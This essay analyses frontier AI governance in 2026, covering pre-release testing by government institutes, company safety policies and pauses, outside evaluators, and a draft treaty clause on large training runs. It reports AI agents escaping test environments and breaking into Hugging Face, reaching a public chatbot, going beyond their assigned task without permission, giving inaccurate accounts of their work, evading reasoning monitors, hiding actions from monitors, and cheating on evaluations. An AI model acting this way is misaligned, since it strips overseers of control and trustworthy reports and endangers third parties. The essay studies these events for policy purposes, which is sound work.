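The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure, in which national security officials set a classified standard for cyber capabilities and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers for up to 30 days of access before they first release those models to selected "trusted partners". The federation objected that one official both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes.

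The framework is formally voluntary, but the companies had recently seen the same government block models, so they had reason to feel pressure to comply with its requests. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that they believe in testing.

UK AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, a minister told the House of Lords in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it gave UK AISI no access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organization outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

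On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official, who said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request, an earlier restriction or its own judgment.

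The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech the next day, saying Britain had worked with the US government to keep its early access, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

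UK AISI has tested new models since then. Narayan said it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and in November it received GPT-6.2 Astra before release. He did not say whether Anthropic had provided Mythos 5.1. Britain still depends on American goodwill for access, because lobbying by a friendly government is what restored it.

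### What has become law

Some politicians also want laws to address problems that voluntary testing has missed. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that UK AISI's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). The institutes concentrate on severe security risks, so even a thorough test might not have caught this problem.

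The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding access to a model, fining its developer, or ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. Meta refused to sign it but must still comply with the Act.

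California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators took part. A company can meet this last requirement by reporting that no outsider tested the model. New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. The New York legislature's original bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

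Coercion has therefore done the most to make companies test their own models, while testing by government scientists still depends largely on the companies' consent. Officials have a legal right to see a model before release in only a few places, and in Washington and London they rely mostly on voluntary agreements.

### Who stands outside

Meta signed the Seoul commitments but does not appear in the CAISI agreements announced in August 2024 and May 2026. Chinese developers are even less involved in testing before release. The British and American institutes have tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, but these were open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. A developer can't effectively recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

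China requires its own form of testing before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The rules focus heavily on political and other forbidden content, and they give foreign institutes no access. Chinese companies are therefore used to the idea that a government may examine a model before release, but not to the version of the norm that spread from Bletchley Park.

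Downloadable models limit what the norm can achieve. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, testing an American model before release gives defenders several months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities, but it doesn't keep those capabilities out of circulation.

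### From adoption to internalization

Pre-deployment testing is probably in what Finnemore and Sikkink call the cascade stage, at least among Western governments and their leading developers. New members have joined partly because others already had, and governments still disagree about whose test should come first. Internalization has gone furthest inside the institutes. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and the American center kept testing under a president who disliked its original purpose. The staff have tools, contacts and routines they can reuse for each new model.

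Public expectation of testing is growing too, though more slowly. UK AISI's director answered to a parliamentary committee chairman for the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1, and members of Congress asked in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing. Neither could have happened five years earlier, because no such testing existed.

There is less evidence that companies have absorbed the norm. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing and said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners as quickly as possible. Like the American officials who explained why they needed land mines in Korea, it recognized that others expected something different, but it still released the model to its American partners. Companies also have internal safety policies, and some have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which could make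 testing more routine. But no company in these cases publicly held back a model because a government institute tested it and found it too dangerous.

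## Do AI firms keep their own safety rules when it costs them?

AI companies also write safety rules for themselves, and in 2026 two of them paused some of their training and one shelved a new model. In a safety policy, a developer names capability thresholds, such as the ability to seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses one. Some policies also set conditions for pausing development.

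OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

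A company can rewrite its own safety policy, so following the current version is weak evidence that it has internalized the rules. Stronger evidence would be keeping a rule even though doing so hurts its business, ideally when no outsider would have noticed a breach. We would also expect a company that has internalized its rules to change them because of new evidence about risk, not a competitor's plans, and to seriously consider employees' objections.

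### Rules for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do, and many responded by creating special offices, written rules and grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman traced how these spread across 346 organizations and argued that they showed attention to the law but could leave hiring and promotion much as before. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues found that federal judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

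Some of these structures did work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly 2006) compared 708 workplaces over three decades and found that making particular people responsible for results did more to increase the number of women and Black managers than diversity training did. By analogy, an AI safety policy is more likely to affect what a firm does if someone outside the product team can stop a training run or a release, and if outsiders can find out whether that person ever has.

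Edelman's concern applies to California's AI law, which requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, since a vaguer framework is easier to follow. Public scorecards have a related weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. The average was 52 percent, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. They could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company could lose points for good work it didn't disclose, or gain them for published procedures it seldom used.

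### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version without the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy added regular risk reports and public plans for safety work.

A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its pledge before it had to pause. It did so openly, like the governments that left the landmine ban, but unlike them it did not need a parliamentary vote or six months' notice.

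Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to this kind of slippage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalized deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The managers believed they were following sound procedure. Exceptions had become routine, whereas Koh expects organizations to make a habit of following rules.

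Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, past success taken as proof of safety, divisions of labor that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. They find all four in AI development. The fourth resembles what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally supervised.

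They studied three disasters, so their cases can't show how often organizations with the same weaknesses avoid one. They also concede that rewritten policies and departing safety researchers are consistent with companies learning from experience. To tell learning from drift, they propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitive events. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, but by that test Anthropic's February rewrite looks more like drift, because it tied pausing to the company's lead over rivals. OpenAI's changes that August followed an accident, so they look more like learning.

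### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7 OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and many Astra workloads had to wait until they met new security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

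The lasting burdens may be better evidence than the pause itself. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it monitors. It also adopted a procedure that requires whoever wants to continue to justify doing so. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

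On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took much longer than the August procedure allowed.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The company announced this only on October 23. Its most advanced models now train without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says this restriction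 will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

The September pause is better evidence of internalization than the August one. The Hugging Face incident was widely known by August, but the September pause seems to have begun about five days before OpenAI disclosed the new incident. The company may still have expected the new incident to become public, since so many people were looking for similar ones.

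Anthropic's pause was narrower. On August 31 it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This was far less than a halt to development, but it came six months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so in this respect the company's conduct was better than its written commitment.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

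On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In OpenAI's own tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI could have released the model without disclosing these faults, so its decision is some of the best evidence that a company's internal standards can affect a release.

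The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after the scrapped model would have come out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

OpenAI explained its decision in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High for AI self-improvement. These ratings call for safeguards but do not forbid release. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, including more monitoring for misbehavior and tighter access to versions that refuse fewer requests.

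GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Misleading reports were one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is troubling that its replacement, GPT-6.2, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure. OpenAI may still have applied the same standard, because GPT-6.2 could be worse than GPT-6 but still much better than GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need a pass mark fixed in advance to tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

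### Employees who spoke up

Many employees of AI companies want their companies to be able to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not ask for an immediate pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that they disagreed about how useful the tools would be. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

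Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both companies welcomed the idea. Signing required little, since the letter committed nobody to anything. The signatories also argued that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, an argument close to enforcement theory. They seem to believe in restraint but doubt that belief is enough without rules that also bind their rivals.

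In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

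Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. The three fired researchers warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether.

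### What the outside evaluators may see and publish

On September 12 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and independent assessment, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

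| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models, training data and flagged behavior; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
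| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; approved staff | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms give it some independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may redact confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

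These terms fall well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check matters most for distinguishing real rules from ceremonial ones.

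Anthropic gave METR broader terms in October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and access similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, but they can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly challenge its redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

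Even limited access can produce useful results. In a pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public.

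### Lawsuits, investors and reputation

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

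No court has ruled on California's claims yet, but if the state proves them, the case will be strong evidence of decoupling at OpenAI. The state's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's reports of losing control of agents during testing, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Using a company's disclosures against it may lead the company to take its promises more seriously, but it also gives other companies a reason to look less hard for incidents.

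Fear of liability could explain much of OpenAI's caution. Alabama opened an investigation in late August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This was after the first pause, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen an investigation as soon as the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The company also had reason to fear regulation, since the US government had already blocked or delayed models that year.

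The influence of investors is harder to judge. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another escape could have frightened investors, but so could falling behind Anthropic. Concern for its reputation is also consistent with the timing, because both pauses came after OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits.

In the autumn of 2026 these outside pressures mostly favored caution, so the pauses don't show how much the companies would restrain themselves without that pressure. A better test will be whether OpenAI still pays for the extra monitoring and still trains its models offline once public attention fades and a competitor gains an advantage by doing neither.

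## Could AI researchers, labs and safety institutes make states keep an AI treaty?

Governments that signed a treaty on frontier AI would depend on others to carry it out. Independent researchers would help define the dangers, companies would have to change how they train models, and government institutes would do the testing. In the ozone and arms control cases, experts had the most influence when they agreed with one another, had access to the governments on all sides, could safely give unwelcome advice, and dealt with things that outsiders could check. None of the three AI groups meets all these conditions.

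| Group | Agreement | Access on all sides | Independence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Strong on what to study, weak on what to forbid | Some contact with officials in the West and China | Mixed, since many rely on companies or a few donors | Published methods, but seldom unreleased models |
| Companies | Broad on testing, weak on slowing down | Mostly to their own governments | Low | Mainly what they choose to disclose |
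| Government institutes | Growing, among allies | Good among allies, little with China | Fairly high toward companies, low toward their own governments | Test results, when they publish them |

### What scientists from rival countries have signed

The boldest joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior scientists, mostly from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, speaking only for themselves, agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. They also asked governments to register large training runs.

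The Singapore government brought together a wider group in April 2025, and again in May 2026, to agree on priorities for safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office also took part, but the contributor list includes nobody from the American testing center.

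The 2025 edition sorted the research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gave more attention to AI agents and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It sets no limit on training and gives nobody a right to inspect. It lists defining clear red lines for loss of control as a research priority, which suggests that the Beijing list was not precise enough to use. The contributors say that agreeing on research and sharing much of it serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". Downs and his colleagues would call that a shallow agreement, and it is weak evidence of whether the same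 people would support one that put them at a competitive disadvantage.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on risks and makes no policy recommendations. Contributors from 33 countries worked on the January 2025 edition, and China was among the governments that named members of its advisory panel. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against.

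These documents become milder as governments get more involved. Scientists acting alone proposed prohibitions, while the bodies that governments helped set up review evidence. This division of labor is partly sensible, since a panel that recommended policies might lose the trust of governments that dislike those policies. But it also means that no group yet has both official standing and the common policy project that Haas thought an epistemic community needed.

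Experts disagree widely once they propose specific limits. Most treaty proposals would regulate models whose training takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The ozone scientists and diplomats also argued about how deep the cuts should be, but they knew which chemicals the cuts would apply to.

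### What Chinese participants can do at home

Some of the Chinese participants have official roles. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, became chair of a government expert committee on AI governance in 2019. Hu Naying works at a research institute under China's industry ministry. She contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus and co-wrote *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) with British and American researchers. The paper is about the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Hu could take an idea from Singapore to officials who draft Chinese standards.

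She also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax took part. The contributors want a global framework centered on the United Nations and discuss the danger of losing control of AI. They also criticize "technological blockades" and refer to a community with a shared future for humankind, a standard phrase in Xi Jinping's foreign policy.

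Chinese experts can therefore discuss extreme risks openly and put them into documents that officials will read. It is harder to tell whether they change what the leadership wants. They might write in official language because it persuades officials, or because they are allowed to say only what the leadership has already accepted. The Soviet physicist Velikhov, by comparison, persuaded Gorbachev to let American scientists monitor a nuclear test site. No Chinese AI scientist is publicly known to have won a similar concession.

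The two governments control the official channel. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported this in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel is a modest start, but once officials use it to report accidents, they could later use it to give notice of training runs.

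Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies, researchers and campaigners now take part in most international work on AI, but that states still make the decisive choices in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments. This is a reason not to expect too much of experts, who can propose a text but can't make governments sign it.

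### Researchers with shared values and few outside checks

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that AI safety researchers already form an epistemic community. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Much of the community shares the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and of longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, which gives them continuing influence on how governments discuss AI.

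Haas expected experts to share values, so that alone is no objection, but a treaty also needs the support of people who don't share those values. An official in New Delhi or Beijing may see the experts' advice as serving the cause of one mainly Western movement. Ahmed and colleagues also note that many AI ethics researchers care more about harms that have already occurred. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extreme risks built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

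Independent checking is one of those strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten AI safety papers and found none whose main claim outsiders had replicated, audited or attacked. Only one person coded the papers, and with such a small sample the true share of papers checked in these ways could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations.

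Navaie proposes a code under which a separate team would try to break any major safety claim before others relied on it. This would help with a treaty, because a foreign government has little reason to accept a finding that only the author's colleagues have examined. It would also make Haas's test more meaningful, because researchers can only abandon a mistaken belief if somebody is looking for the mistake.

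### Companies with a stake in the answer

Companies know the most about frontier models and have the most to lose from limits on them. Bengio and colleagues say revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400 percent in a year. Company scientists can still give honest advice, and more than a thousand employees signed the 2026 call for tools to pace automated research. But their employers decide what they may publish and whether they keep their jobs.

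DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected regulation and had a substitute to sell. An AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. A leading company might still welcome a limit that also held back its competitors, and Chinese officials have good reason to look for that motive in any American proposal. The companies' support would be more convincing if the rule burdened the leader at least as much as everyone else.

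Companies matter more for carrying out a treaty than for promoting one. The engineers who schedule training runs would have to treat a rule about those runs as a routine step, much as a Pentagon program manager requests treaty clearance for a weapons test.

### Institutes that can test but not compel

On October 12, 2026, UK AISI announced a plan to develop good practice for companies that build frontier models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that existing practices have fallen behind and that risks now appear earlier, during model development. AISI wants to work with companies and other institutes on methods that could later contribute to formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

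The approach suits internalization theory well. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to turn norms into habits, and engineers are more likely to adopt a method they helped to design. Treaty negotiators could then copy a working standard instead of inventing one. But companies can refuse anything expensive, so the practices that survive may be the ones they were already willing to follow.

In October 2026 the American center, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, under these practices companies should confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work, and should notify the government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government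 Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British ministers want to go further and legislate, by amending a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

Neither institute can act alone. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and the September 2026 access dispute showed how easily Washington could interrupt its work. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think that Britain could be an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. That is plausible for research on verification methods, but less so for testing models that Britain receives only with American consent.

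The institutes also lack the researchers' contacts with China. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance from the international network of institutes, which has been renamed but still has ten members, none of them Chinese. A treaty with China would need the institutes' staff to work with the scientists who have those contacts.

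The institutes also measure something harder to check than an underground nuclear test, because some AI models can recognize an evaluation and change their behavior. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A treaty should therefore rely as far as possible on facts outside the model, such as the size of a training run, its location and whether the developer gave notice.

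### A sample clause on large training runs

The following invented clause requires notice and joint testing.

1. Each party shall require every developer in its territory, including government bodies, to notify the national authority at least 60 days before a training run that will take a model's total training computation above the threshold in Annex A.
2. The notice shall state the planned computation, the site, the starting date and the safeguards against escape and theft. It need not include code, training data or the model itself. The authority shall send the notice to the other parties within seven days.
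3. Before the run starts, the authority and testers from at least one other party shall jointly test the developer's most capable existing model and the security of the site, using the methods in Annex B.
4. If the tests reveal a failure listed in Annex B, the authority shall delay the run until the developer has repaired it. The authority shall give its decision and reasons to the other parties.
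5. The parties shall review both annexes every year. A change shall apply only to runs notified after its publication.

Annex A could begin with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. The clause counts total computation because a developer might otherwise split one large run into several small ones.

The testers examine an existing model because the new one doesn't exist yet. They can find out whether the developer can contain the kind of system it already has, but not whether the new model will be safe. OpenAI failed at such containment in September 2026, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot. The schedule is also realistic, since it leaves at least 53 days after the notice reaches the other parties, and the voluntary American framework for cyber testing calls for no more than 30 days of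 access from developers.

Fuller's criteria help to find the clause's weak points.

| Criterion | How the clause does | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Good on paper, since it covers government projects | Refusing the military exemption that some parties would demand |
| Promulgation | Partial, because published test questions would let developers prepare for them | Publishing the standard for passing and keeping only the questions secret |
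| Non-retroactivity | Good, since new thresholds don't affect runs already notified | A rule for runs under way when the treaty takes effect |
| Clarity | Mixed: the number is exact, but it is unclear whether later small adjustments to a large model need notice | Requiring a new notice whenever the total grows by another tenth |
| Non-contradiction | Doubtful, since export controls or secrecy laws may forbid what the clause requires | A duty to change those laws before joining |
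| Realistic demands | Good, because developers must repair listed failures, not prove that a model is safe | Money and staff for countries without a testing institute |
| Constancy | Fair, since the duty stays the same while the numbers change yearly | A fast procedure reserved for real emergencies |
| Congruence | Unknown until officials apply it | Regular meetings at which parties must explain late notices and refused tests |

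Careful drafting can make the clause meet most of these criteria. Generality is the hardest to secure, because each government will want to exempt the runs that most worry other governments. Congruence depends on whether authorities follow the clause in practice. If they send notices late and nobody protests, Brunnée and Toope would expect officials to stop regarding the clause as law, however well it is drafted.

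### What national law would add

Suppose a developer has sent its notice and the joint test finds a way for agents to escape from the site, but the head of government wants the run to start anyway because a foreign rival is ahead.

If the country has only signed the treaty, the developer may have no duty of its own to wait for clearance. American leaders accepted the obligation in the Avena judgment but had no domestic power to enforce it, and the United States did not carry out the judgment. A statute would forbid the developer to start without clearance, set a penalty and let a court enforce the ban. The head of government would then have to persuade the legislature to change the law, or break it openly.

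A national authority employs people who understand the problem and have a duty to act on it. It should have its own budget and should not answer to the ministry that buys or promotes AI, to avoid the conflict of interest at the Pentagon, where the official responsible for treaty decisions also buys weapons. Its staff would record the reasons for their decisions, which later officials or a court could use. They would also work with foreign testers at every large training run. If the parties' developers began ten such runs a year, the testers would meet ten times, far more often than ministers meet at summits. Koh expects states to internalize a rule through this kind of repeated interaction.

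The government might avoid the statute by reinterpreting it. Its lawyers could argue that reinforcement learning on a finished model is not a "training run", much as Sofaer argued that the ABM Treaty's testing ban did not cover lasers. A condition like the one the Senate attached to the INF Treaty in 1988 would hold the government to the meaning it gave when it asked for approval. The legislature should apply the condition only to the main terms, because if it also covered the annexes, every new threshold would need another vote.

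None of this would keep a country in the treaty. The legislature could require its own consent for withdrawal, but a frightened legislature might give it, as the parliaments of Finland and the Baltic states did when their countries left the treaty banning land mines. The domestic law would be more durable if it did not lapse automatically when the treaty ended, because its opponents would have to repeal it separately.

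### A stronger published proposal

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that goes further. It would also set a computing threshold, but the parties would have to audit models, information security and company governance above that threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable. In the sample clause, however, each country's own authority decides on a delay.

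Their version offers better protection against a government that wants its country's leading AI company to win. A national authority may find reasons to approve a training run that its government wants, while foreign institutes have less reason to do so. Their version also covers company governance, which the sample clause omits even though weak internal controls can make good technical controls ineffective.

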